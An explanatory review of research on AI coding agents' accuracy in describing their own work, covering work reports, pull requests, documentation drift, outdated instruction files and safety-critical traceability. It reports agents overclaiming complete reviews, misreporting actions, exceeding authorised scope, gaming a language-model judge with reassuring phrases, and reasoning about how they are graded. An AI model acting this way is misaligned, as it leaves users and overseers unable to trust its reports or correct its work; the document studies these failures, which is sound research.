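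The rise in share may also reflect a change in which tools people used. Inaccurate reports made up 27% of episodes for agents run from the command line and 20% for agents inside a code editor, and the data contain more command-line sessions in later months. The share rose within each type of tool, but the increases were not statistically significant. The overall trend is therefore weak evidence that newer agents are worse at reporting relative to their other faults.

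Only 9% of all misalignment episodes had a visible resolution, and in 91% of those the agent corrected the problem only after the developer objected. The agent corrected itself unprompted in 3%.

### Pull request descriptions

A pull request description is a kind of work report that many people may read. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents. They gave each description a score between 0 and 1 for how well it matched the code changes:

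score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The file-type part checks whether the agent changed the kinds of files it mentions, such as tests. The task-type part compares the wording with the type of task, such as a bug fix. The 406 pull requests (1.7%) that scored below 0.61 counted as strong mismatches.

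This method misses many mismatched descriptions. If the web shop's agent wrote that login links expire after 15 minutes when the code allows 60, the description could still get a high score. Gong and colleagues compared the scores with human judgments of 600 pull requests. The published results imply that people found 42 clear mismatches, that the score caught 23 of them, and that people had judged about a quarter of the descriptions it flagged as matching. If both error rates held in the full collection, the true share of clear mismatches would be about 2.4%. This estimate is rough because the researchers selected the 600 to cover different score ranges rather than to be representative. They also counted partly mismatched descriptions as matching.

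Two annotators classified the problems in 432 descriptions that partly or clearly mismatched the agent's changes. The most common problem, found in 45.4%, was claiming changes the agent had not implemented. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained placeholder or generic text.

Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the strongly mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Much of this gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 mismatches and had 3.4% of those accepted. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are roughly 62% and 82%. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so some of the mismatched pull requests may have been abandoned plans. Maintainers would have had good reason to reject those whatever the description claimed.

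The accepted pull requests also took longer to merge when the description was mismatched, averaging 55.8 hours instead of 16.0. Both differences remained after Gong and colleagues accounted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. Even so, the description may not have caused the rejection or delay, since an agent that describes its work badly may also have done it badly.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) found that agents' descriptions generally match their changes about as well as people's do. The study compared 24,014 merged pull requests from agents with 5,081 from people. It measured similarity using models that turn text and code into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with related meanings. On a scale where 1 is the closest match, the average similarity between description and code was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people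 with one model, and 0.83 for agents and 0.78 for people with another.

Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found more mixed results. Agents' commit messages matched the code more closely than people's did, with a median similarity of 0.72 compared with 0.68. Agents did slightly worse than people at summarising whole pull requests (0.86 compared with 0.88).

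A false description can still score high on similarity. "The link expires after 15 minutes" and "the link expires after 60 minutes" are very similar sentences, but at most one describes the code correctly. Pham and Ghaleb's score for whole pull requests has another weakness. It compares the description with the commit messages, so if an agent makes the same false claim in both, they will match. Ogenrwot and Businge included only merged pull requests, which probably removed many of the worst descriptions. Still, their results are good evidence that agents usually write about the right topic.

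All three pull request studies used the same public dataset, AIDev. In the version that Pham and Ghaleb used, the agent contributions date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the results describe older agents.

### Why the percentages differ

The main figures, 37%, 23% and 1.7%, are shares of different things:

| | Yang and colleagues | Tang and colleagues | Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
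| Result | 37% | 23% | 1.7% |
| Share of | Work reports | Problems raised by developers | Pull requests |
| What counts | At least one false or unsupported claim | A misreport that the developer objected to | A very low match score |
| How they found it | People compared claims with session records | A language model read the conversations | A formula compared the description with the changes |

All three could be true of the same work. Imagine 100 sessions, each ending with a report and a pull request. Thirty-seven of the reports contain an unfaithful claim. The developers notice and object to seven of these, and they also object to 24 other problems, such as ignored instructions. Misreports make up seven of the 31 objections, or 23%. Most of the unfaithful claims concern tests or how the software behaves, which Gong and colleagues' formula can't check, so it flags only two of the 100 pull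 requests.

The 37% is the most relevant figure for deciding how much to trust a report. The 23% depends on how many other problems developers complain about, and the 1.7% covers only descriptions that barely fit the code.

### Incomplete evidence and lost context

Some false reports come from ordinary mistakes in reasoning. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a program failed because its database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist. But the routine it used discarded every instruction, because each block of instructions began with a comment. In another case, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a simple stand-in for the program that would load it. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

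A human programmer could have made either mistake. But if carelessness were the whole explanation, agents should sometimes report that working code is broken. None of Yang and colleagues' 11 types of unfaithful claim describes understated success. This suggests that carelessness isn't the whole explanation, although users may rarely challenge reports that understate success. Gong and colleagues also found descriptions that left out significant changes, so agents don't always exaggerate how much they did.

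Another possible cause is lost context, when an early result has dropped out of the text the model is working from. Tang and colleagues identified it as a cause in only 4.3% of all their episodes. It could be more important for false reports in particular, because the conversation didn't reveal the cause of about half of those.

A controlled test suggests that agents also misreport work when lost context is unlikely to be the cause. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files and report how they had scoped the review. The five tasks included a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. Each task's files fit in every model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

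The researchers used the record of tool calls to determine which files each agent had seen. They were lenient, counting a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. The agents still missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). Their reports on those incomplete reviews fell into three groups:

| Report on an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed that the review was complete | 409 | 52.8% |
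| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had seen every file.

More thorough work didn't make the reports more honest. In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to give parts of the review to subagents, which are agents that work under the main one. More reviews then covered every file, but when a review was incomplete, the main agent failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Delegation can also introduce errors, because the main agent may know some of the work only from a subagent's summary. Smyth and colleagues quote an admission in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users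 without verifying them".

The rates from this test are too high to apply to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thorough reading, partly because simpler tasks didn't reliably produce the behaviour. But the test shows that a model can report complete coverage even when it has evidence of its own omissions available.

### Does training reward the appearance of success?

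Much of a coding agent's later training uses reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests, a person or another language model. If the grader reads the agent's report without checking the work, the agent can score well by claiming to have done more than it did.

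Suppose a report of complete work earns one point if the grader believes it and nothing if the grader finds it false, while an honest report of partial work earns *r* points. If the grader detects false claims with probability *q*, overclaiming scores higher on average than honesty whenever 1 − *q* > *r*. If honest partial work earns half a point, the grader would have to catch more than half of all false claims for honesty to score higher.

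Graders also often give one score for the whole attempt, so a false sentence in an otherwise successful attempt receives the same reward as the good code.

Smyth and colleagues describe two ways this could produce overclaiming. A model may learn that convincing reports earn points even when the work is incomplete. Or the training tasks may be so easy that the model always finishes them. Reporting completion would then earn the same reward as completing the work, and the model might learn only to report completion. Later, it might stop partway through a long or tedious task and still report that it had finished. Better graders would help with the first problem, but the second would also require harder training tasks.

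In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) collected attempts at simulated customer service tasks, such as changing a flight, where a program checks whether the agent made the right changes. In the airline and retail tasks, agents claimed success at the end of 45% to 48% of failed attempts. In another test, agents carried out tasks in email, payment and other personal apps. Among failures where the agent gave an explicit status, it reported success in 76%. These are percentages of failures, not of all attempts.

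Advani then asked five language models to judge whether customer service agents had completed their tasks. Given one false success and one real success, the best judge could identify the false one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Confident language seemed to cause some of the errors, since removing the agent's closing message raised the score of one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 58% to 64%.

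The comparison with honest failures is more relevant to training. When judges compared an attempt that falsely claimed success with one that admitted failure, they rated the honest attempt as more likely to have failed in about 70% to 82% of pairs. Both attempts had failed, so a judge that rewarded apparent completion would usually favour the agent that made the false claim.

This supports one step in the reward explanation, but Advani didn't train any agents. The judges were older models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, and newer ones may be harder to fool. Graders that run tests wouldn't make this mistake, but they may not check the report at all.

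*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained against a language-model judge. The model simulated software environments by predicting what a tool or website would return after an agent's action. It learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions, which raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate.

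The developers changed the scoring in response. Part of the reward now came from programs that checked whether a prediction was right, and the judge required exact matches for content with only one correct answer. They also showed the judge only the prediction, not the model's reasoning.

This is direct evidence that training can teach a model to insert false reassurance, but the model was a simulator rather than a coding agent reporting its own work. The effect also depends on the judge. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

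The closest evidence about agents' own reports concerns OpenAI's o3. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed the model's false claims about its actions on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI reported reducing the problem by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. If changing the reward reduced the false claims, the original reward was probably at least part of the cause.

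That training didn't solve the problem for later models. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models claimed full coverage in 48% of their incomplete reviews. In 94%, they either made that claim or didn't mention what they had skipped. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it skipped work it could have done.

The reward explanation fits some other findings less well. In Advani's tests with personal apps, 88% of classified failures on the easiest tasks were false successes, compared with 70% on the hardest. If agents overclaimed to avoid difficult work, that share should be higher on hard tasks. Some of the agents may not have noticed that they had failed.

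A simpler cause may be habit. People usually write "fixed the bug, all tests pass" after they have fixed the bug and run the tests. A model that learned from millions of such messages could end its own the same way, whether or not it has done the work, and later training could strengthen or weaken that habit. This would explain some overclaiming even if training never rewarded it, but the o3 result is harder to explain this way.

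Rewards probably contribute to overclaiming, but nobody has measured how much in current coding agents. A good experiment would train two copies of an agent on the same tasks and score the accuracy of reports for only one. Evaluators have recorded agents deliberately misdescribing their actions, though most false reports show little evidence of intent.

### What AI companies report about their own models

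AI companies publish system cards that describe how they tested a new model, and some of the 2026 cards cover honesty about coding work. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those two models reports that Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the test measures what its name suggests, false summaries are not an unavoidable result of how language models work.

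A low rate of false accounts on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. When Smyth and colleagues tested Fable 5, it left 53 of 100 reviews incomplete and claimed full coverage in 39 of those. Honesty can also decline in later models. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. That finding is about falsehoods the model was told to assert, not unprompted claims about finished work.

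OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. In that simulation, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags cover misbehaviour in general, so they don't show how much the accuracy of Astra's reports improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. It also discusses "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded. A model that does this could behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

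The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which had fallen short on safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. It was due to power ChatGPT and Codex the following month. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that, according to OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within the scope the user had authorised and at reporting the actions it had taken. A newer model can therefore report its work less reliably than its predecessor. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests before release.

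## Documents that disagree with the code

People usually read a work report once, to decide whether to accept the work, but a README, design document or context file stays in the repository, where people and agents may rely on it for years. Such a document can disagree with the code because it was never accurate, or because the code changed and the document wasn't updated, which is called documentation drift.

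### How a document comes to be wrong

The web shop's `docs/login.md`, which still describes the old password form, is a case of drift.

Some documents describe a plan that nobody carried out. Suppose the owner listed a `src/payments/` folder in the context file during the first week, then decided to use an outside payment service. The folder never existed, but its entry looks just like the accurate ones around it.

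A document can also contain a rule that the code already breaks. Suppose the context file includes the line "Code in `src/auth/` must not import from `src/db/`", but six files in `src/auth/` already do. The line is then wrong as a description of the existing code.

A summary can also be wrong because its author misunderstood the code. An agent might read the function that creates login links but not the one that accepts them, and write that each link works only once.

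Reminding developers to update documents when they change code would help only with `docs/login.md`. The payments folder, the import rule and the claim about single-use links were wrong or misleading from the start.

### Code changes without document changes

*Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) examined 29,669 pull requests that five coding agents had opened in 2,585 repositories. It sorted the changed files by name and location, counting source code, configuration and build files as code, and Markdown files, text files and anything in a `docs/` folder as documentation. A pull request counted as drift if it changed at least one code file and no documentation file, and 63.2% met this definition.

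The rate was 55.2% for new features and 77.5% for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. It also varied by agent, from 48.1% for Claude Code to 72.8% for Devin. OpenAI's Codex produced about two thirds of the pull requests, but leaving it out changes the overall rate only slightly, to 65.3%.

The 63.2% is only a proxy for the share of pull requests that made a document wrong. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn did not check whether any document needed to change, and many refactorings don't require it. They also couldn't see updates to code comments or to documentation outside the repository. Other limits of the method lower the figure. For example, if the web shop's agent had replaced the password form and corrected a typo in the README, its pull request would have counted as documented.

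The figure also doesn't show whether agents neglect documentation more than people do, because the data on human pull requests didn't list the changed files. The agents' pull requests date from December 2024 to August 2025, and newer agents may behave differently.

### Why larger changes seemed to need more fixes

De Michele and Tantithamthavorn also examined whether undocumented changes needed more bug fixes later. At first, undocumented changes seemed to need fewer. Merged pull requests with documentation averaged 3.78 fixes to the same files within 30 days, compared with 2.11 for those without.

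But the pull requests with documentation were also much larger, averaging 24.8 files instead of 6.4, and a larger change has more files that could need a later fix. Suppose one pull request changes ten files, each with a 14% chance of needing a later fix, and another changes three files, each with a 15% chance. On average, 1.4 files from the larger one will need a fix and 0.45 from the smaller one, even though each file in the larger one is slightly less likely to need it.

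Comparing pull requests with similar numbers of code files did not remove the problem, partly because the count included fixes that touched the documentation files. So the researchers looked at the 177,743 changes to code files individually, and the result reversed. Within 30 days, 15.3% of the files changed without documentation had a later fix, compared with 14.1% of those changed with it. Within 90 days, the figures were 16.6% and 14.9%.

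This difference is small, and missing documentation may not be the cause, because the comparison did not control for the type of task. Only 23.2% of bug-fix pull requests included documentation, and a file that has just needed one fix may well need another. That could produce a difference of this size even if documentation had no effect on bugs.

The evidence that undocumented code tends to stay undocumented is somewhat stronger. When an agent changed a file without updating documentation, a later pull request changed both that file and some documentation within 90 days in 24% of cases, compared with 48% when the first change included documentation. Some projects document more than others, but within projects that had both kinds of change, a difference of about 19 percentage points remained (95% confidence interval 3 to 35). The later update may have concerned something else, so the 24% doesn't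 measure how often anyone added the missing documentation.

### What agents do with documents

*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) examines how agents read and write documents in 557 sessions from SWE-chat. Of the 94,813 actions extracted from these sessions, 3,033 involved a document. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md made up 35% of these, plans, logs and other working notes that agents write for themselves made up 25%, and API references made up only 1.3%. The 25% figure is provisional because a language model classified many of the files and nobody checked its labels. The 35% figure excludes instruction files that the harness loads automatically, so agents see instruction files more often than it suggests.

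Agents wrote documents almost as often as they consulted them, with 1,401 edits and new files compared with 1,615 reads and searches. In a separate set of pull requests, Gao and Chen found 2,516 that first changed code and documents in different commits, and the code came first in 82.5% of them. Agents' documents therefore describe finished code more often than they plan it, which gives the agent a chance to check the description against the code.

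Gao and Chen found no recorded case of an agent explicitly checking code against a document. Agents ran a test within the next three actions after 0.5% of document consultations, compared with 2.2% at other points in the sessions. The difference remained after Gao and Chen accounted for the stage of the work.

Gao and Chen's result is evidence that agents rarely make verification a visible part of their work, but it doesn't prove that they never compare documents with code. The logs show which files an agent opened but not what it concluded from them, so an agent that reads a design document and then the source code may be comparing them. In an experiment discussed below, Claude Code noticed nearly every conflict between an instruction file and the code, without a separate checking step.

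### Missing files and folders

Checking whether a folder exists is easier than checking whether a document needed an update. Ghimire and Damian collected 41,090 references to files and folders from context files in 3,346 open-source projects, then looked for each path in the early 2026 version of its repository. Their program could not find 5.3% of them. After correcting for false alarms, they estimate that 2.2% of all the references were real errors (95% confidence interval 1.9% to 2.6%).

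READMEs in the same projects contained only 1,857 paths, of which an estimated 3.5% were real errors. In projects where both kinds of document named paths, the rates were closer, at about 2.1% and 3.3%, and Ghimire and Damian treat them as similar. On this simple measure, the descriptions developers write for agents are about as accurate as those they write for people.

The estimate that slightly more than half of the real errors were wrong from the start depends heavily on the correction for false alarms:

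| | Missing paths | Real errors in the reviewed sample | Estimated real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never existed while the document named them | 1,737 | 31% | About 540 |
| Existed at first, then disappeared | 445 | 30 of 32 | About 420 |

Without the correction, 80% of the errors would appear to have been present from the start. Some context files used a file's old name after someone had renamed it, and one wrote `skill.md` for `SKILL.md`, so not all of these errors were inventions. For 27 of the 76 confirmed errors, a file with the same name existed elsewhere in the repository, which suggests that someone had moved the file or renamed a folder.

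Ghimire and Damian also followed 44,732 paths that were correct when someone added them to a context file. Over a median follow-up of 1.7 months, 1,151 of them (2.6%) became outdated. About half of those did so within 20 days of being added, perhaps because the project was still taking shape.

By the end of the study, people or agents had removed or corrected 61% of the outdated paths. Most of these fixes came in the same commit as the code change, and only 8% took more than 30 days. The remaining 445 paths had been wrong for a median of 59 days. Whoever moves a file seems to either update the context file right away or leave it outdated.

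These projects had used context files for only a short time, so the share of outdated paths could rise as the files age. Thirty-eight percent of the files had not changed since they were created.

### Outdated names in context files

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, also looked for outdated references to functions, libraries and scripts. They used an existing README checker that compares a repository at two points in time. A reference counts as outdated if the name was in the code when the context file was first committed but has since disappeared. For example, the context file for one part of the Dagu project still listed a function, `runDAGs`, that the developers had apparently renamed.

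Of 356 repositories, 23.0% had at least one outdated name, and half of those had just one. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 2.2% error rate for paths, because it counts repositories rather than individual names. The repositories had an average of about 50 checkable names each, and only 1.3% of all the names were outdated.

The 23.0% figure is rough. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged names and found that 32 were errors, 12 were false alarms and six were unclear. Some of the false alarms were ordinary English words that had once appeared in the code. The tool also misses names that someone added to the context file later, and it discards any name found in neither version of the code, so it cannot detect an invented function.

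### Rules that were broken from the start

Ghimire and Damian also tested dependency rules, which restrict what each part of a program may import. They used a language model to translate sentences such as "the core layer cannot import the interface" into lists of folders and forbidden imports. Ghimire reviewed every translation, and an ordinary program then searched the code for violations. About half of the sentences were too vague to test. The rest yielded 184 rules from 115 projects.

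The program flagged 51 rules as broken on the day they were written, and human reviewers confirmed 33 of these, or 18% of all the rules. The true share is probably higher, because reviewers also checked 40 rules that the program had passed and found violations in five. If the same proportion applied to all 129 rules that passed throughout, about 16 more would be broken, bringing the total to roughly 27%.

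In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, every forbidden import was in the code before the project had a context file. Agents don't seem to have written most of these rules, since 24 of the 33 came from commits with no trace of an agent.

Unlike outdated paths, broken rules rarely got fixed. Of the 51 rules the program flagged, 50 were still broken at the end of the study. Some teams were making progress, such as the one removing an interface library, which had cut its forbidden imports from 132 to 74. But another project, which forbade a standard Go package in its business code despite 107 existing imports, still had all 107 at the end.

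Only 14 new violations were confirmed among 7,480 later commits that could have caused one. Agents had visibly helped with five of the 14. That is 0.29% of agent-assisted commits, compared with 0.16% of the others, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. Ghimire and Damian estimate that a reliable comparison would need about 54,000 commits.

### Design documents written by AI

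There is little direct evidence on how accurate AI-written design documents are, though such documents are now common. In specification-driven development, a developer and an agent first write a specification of what the software should do, and the agent then writes code from it. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public repositories. The study also interviewed 21 practitioners, nearly all of whom had agents draft the specifications. Most of those who used specification-driven tools but had not built one read only parts of the drafts or asked other agents to review them.

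These files are likely to go out of date because many of them name particular functions, file paths, library versions or similar details, which can become wrong when someone changes the code. In 266 active projects, an estimated 77.6% of specifications included details of how to build the software, and three quarters of those named such particulars.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that 81.5% of the specification files had only one recorded commit. Many of the files are records of finished changes, which nobody needs to update, so a single commit doesn't necessarily mean neglect. One popular tool, OpenSpec, keeps such records in an archive alongside its current specifications, and in the sample the archived files outnumbered the current ones by about three to one. An archived file can describe a past change accurately and still mislead an agent that takes it for the current design. The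 study is about how people use specifications, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

The closest thing to a large comparison of accuracy comes from Ghimire and Damian's context files. Their program couldn't find 4.9% of the paths listed in files that an agent had visibly helped create, compared with 5.5% in the other files. These figures include false alarms, and people may have edited the files later, but they don't suggest that agents are worse at listing folders. Explaining how a system works is much harder, so this may not apply to design documents.

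The other evidence comes from small case studies. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) examined their own use of a system in which Claude Code writes a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list. A separate agent checks each document against a list of defects. In the four projects with surviving reviews, the first review found that 15 of 20 documents had a defect serious enough to block progress.

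That suggests first drafts need checking, but it isn't an error rate for descriptions of code. A model did the reviewing, a blocking defect didn't have to be a disagreement with the code, and five of the study's nine features were books or research documents, not software.

*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes an agent that planned a major restructuring of a 717,000-line program. Before changing the program, the agent wrote a specification, then checked it against the source code and revised it over 14 rounds. One pass was evidently not enough, though a single project can't show how typical this is.

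*Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) reports that once specifications in a banking project grew beyond a few pages, the AI sometimes dropped tasks or whole sections without saying so. Looking up every name in the document would not reveal such an omission, because everything that remains could be correct.

Even less is known about architecture decision records, short notes that explain why a team chose one design over another. Abdo and Brom adapted this format for their decision records, but nobody seems to have measured how often AI-written records are accurate. They would also be hard to check, because code can show that the web shop uses a particular database but usually not why the owner chose it. An agent that writes the record afterwards may have to guess the reason.

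### When the next agent believes the document

A document that misdescribes the code can start a feedback loop. An agent reads it at the start of a session and bases new code or documents on it, which later agents then read. The error spreads further if agents rely on the document more than the code.

In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) built projects in which a written standard contradicted the existing code. For example, the standard might require storing money as whole cents while the code used decimal fractions. The agents followed the standard on every disputed point in all 39 trials. They did so even when the researchers swapped the two practices, so that the standard required the worse one.

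A wrong standard was also worse than none. Agents always chose the better practice when the standard agreed with good code, and never when the standard required the worse practice. They chose the better practice 33% of the time when they had only good code to go by, so good code alone was a fairly weak guide.

Coding agents may follow an outdated file even when they notice that it conflicts with the code. In the experiment in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, 90% of choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex CLI mentioned it in only two of 80, and in 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

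The proposed explanation is that agents follow the context file over the code because the harness presents the file as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. When the user's own instructions gave existing code priority, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4% to 91%. This result fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, since a direct instruction would probably change the agents' behaviour whatever the original cause.

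Those experiments used purpose-built projects. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested three outdated instructions from real projects in 732 runs with two Claude models. One instruction gave a test command for a folder that the developers had since moved, and agents used the old folder in 78 of 80 runs. An outdated procedure for adding a component led them to the wrong folder in 55 of 80 runs. An outdated file location had no effect in 84 runs, because none of the tasks required that file.

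The outdated test command found no tests and returned an error, but the agents had passed its output through a second command to shorten it. The second command succeeded, which made the error hard to notice. In 19 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests. An agent that stopped there could have reported a successful check without having tested the code. Agents went on to run real tests in 76 of the 78 runs that used the old folder, and they almost always fixed the bug.

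Agents used an outdated path in 133 runs across the three projects, but mentioned the problem in their final report in only 21. None edited the file containing the wrong instruction or suggested correcting it. Leaving the file alone was reasonable because the task was to fix a bug, but the next session would start with the same instruction.

These experiments suggest that a wrong rule can do more lasting harm than a wrong file path, because code that follows an outdated convention may run without an error to alert the agent.

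### One broken import rule

Suppose the web shop's owner adds a rule that code in `src/auth/` must not import from `src/db/`, and plans to fix the six files that break it but never does. In the next session, an agent adds a "remember me" option to the login. It follows the rule by accessing the database through a new file in `src/services/`, so the login code now accesses the database in two ways.

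The owner then asks for an up-to-date `docs/login.md`. The agent has the rule in its context and has just written code that follows it, so it writes, "The login code has no direct access to the database." The agent has restated the rule as a description of the code, and the description is false. The rule and the document now seem to confirm each other, although the document's claim came from the rule.

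Months later, another agent moves the shop to a new database. It relies on both documents, updates `src/services/` and leaves the login files alone. The six old imports still use the previous database, so some customers can't log in. A search for imports from `src/db/` would have found all six files in seconds, but the agent saw no reason in the documents to run one.

Researchers have measured some of these steps, but not the whole sequence:

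| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The owner writes a rule that existing code breaks | Measured: confirmed for 18% of the rules that Ghimire and Damian tested |
| The old imports stay | Measured: 50 of the 51 flagged rules were still broken at the end of the study |
| An agent follows the rule in new code | Measured for coding conventions, but not for rules about imports between folders |
| An agent rewrites the rule as a description | Inferred |
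| A later agent relies on that description and misses the old files | Inferred from experiments in which agents followed outdated instructions |

Agents have opportunities to pass on errors in this way. In the pull requests Gao and Chen studied, agents changed AGENTS.md in 692 cases and CLAUDE.md in 362. But agents can also correct mistakes when they edit these files, and the quick repair of many outdated paths suggests that some do.

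*The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) argues that coding agents make such errors more damaging, because they can write hundreds of lines a minute from an outdated specification. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect. Agents can also search an entire repository much faster than a person, so they could find the errors faster. To measure the loop directly, researchers could plant one false sentence in a context file, run a long series of ordinary tasks, and count how many later documents repeat it and how many sessions pass before an agent corrects it.

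## Safety-critical software when one agent writes the code and its description

A false description of the code in an aircraft, a car's brakes or a drug pump could lead to a fault that kills someone before anybody notices it, whereas a broken login at the web shop gets fixed after customers complain. Safety assessors therefore want written evidence that safety-critical software does what it should, and much of that evidence describes the code. A coding agent can now write both the code and the descriptions.

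### How safety standards link requirements to code

A safety-critical project starts with requirements, which state what the software must do. Engineers turn the requirements into a design, write code that follows the design, and write tests that check the code's behaviour against the requirements. Traceability means recording how these items relate, so that an engineer can find the code and tests for a requirement, or find out why a piece of code exists. Each item then goes to reviewers who did not write it.

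Each industry has its own standard, and the main ones predate coding agents. DO-178C, the aviation standard, sorts software into levels according to what could happen if it fails. At Level A, a failure may cause deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, and 30 of these require independence, meaning that whoever wrote an item can't be the one who verifies it. Level D, where a failure would have only minor effects, has 26 objectives, and just two require independence.

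| Standard | Field | Independence | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aircraft | Someone other than the author verifies certain items, with more such items at higher levels | In both directions between requirements, code, tests and test results |
| IEC 61508 | Industrial safety systems | A separate person, department or organisation assesses safety, depending on the risk | Recommended in both directions, more strongly at higher risk levels |
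| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | For the highest risk level, the safety assessor must be independent of the department that did the work | From each safety requirement to its source, its implementation and its verification |
| IEC 62304 | Medical devices | No comparable scale for reviewers' independence | Between requirements, tests and the measures that control each hazard |

DO-178C also restricts which tests count toward structural coverage, the measure of how much of the code the tests exercise. Any test used to establish coverage must trace to a requirement, according to a comparison of DO-178C with its predecessor by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Without this rule, engineers could raise coverage by reading the code and writing tests that pass through every part of it, but such tests may only confirm what the code already does. Code that traces to no requirement counts as "extraneous",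 and the developer must identify it.

### Links that a false statement can break

Take an invented drug pump with a requirement, R12, that the pump must stop if more than 1 ml of air passes through the line within 15 minutes. A false statement could break any of the links between R12 and the finished software:

| Link | False statement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement to design | The design document claims that the air-sensor module satisfies R12, but the module only sounds an alarm | Nobody notices that the pump keeps running |
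| Design to code | The document names a function that the agent has since replaced | A reviewer examines code that the pump no longer uses |
| Requirement to test | The trace table lists a test for R12 that only checks the alarm's volume | R12 appears to have a test |
| Test to result | The report gives a pass from an earlier version of the software | The evidence belongs to different code |
| Code to requirement | The agent invents a requirement to justify a function nobody asked for | Unwanted behaviour looks intentional |

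A program can check that a trace table lists a test for every requirement and a requirement for every function, but not that the entries are correct. If an agent fills every cell, the check passes even if half the entries are wrong. To find the wrong entries, a reviewer has to read the tests as well as the table.

### When the description shares the code's mistake

All the errors in the table leave a mismatch that a careful reviewer could find. A misunderstanding that runs through everything the agent writes is harder to catch. Suppose the agent reads R12 as a limit on the size of a single bubble. It writes code that stops the pump for any bubble larger than 1 ml, a design document that describes this rule, and two tests with bubbles of 0.8 ml and 1.2 ml. Both tests pass and together they cover every line of the code, and the trace table is complete. But the pump would keep running if 20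 bubbles of 0.1 ml each, 2 ml of air in total, passed through in ten minutes.

A tester working only from R12 might well have tried many small bubbles. The agent didn't, because it wrote the tests with the same misreading in its context.

A description is therefore a useful check on code only to the extent that its errors are independent of the code's errors. The description itself must depend on the code to be accurate. For example, "The pump stops for any single bubble larger than 1 ml" comes directly from the code and would let a reader who knows R12 spot the fault, whereas "The pump enforces the air limit in R12" would hide it.

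Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis measured this effect for tests in *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026). They collected incorrect programs that five models had written for short Python tasks, leaving out any fault that more than half of the existing tests would catch. They then asked the same models to write tests. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the conversation that contained the faulty code, and 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation where it saw only the task description.

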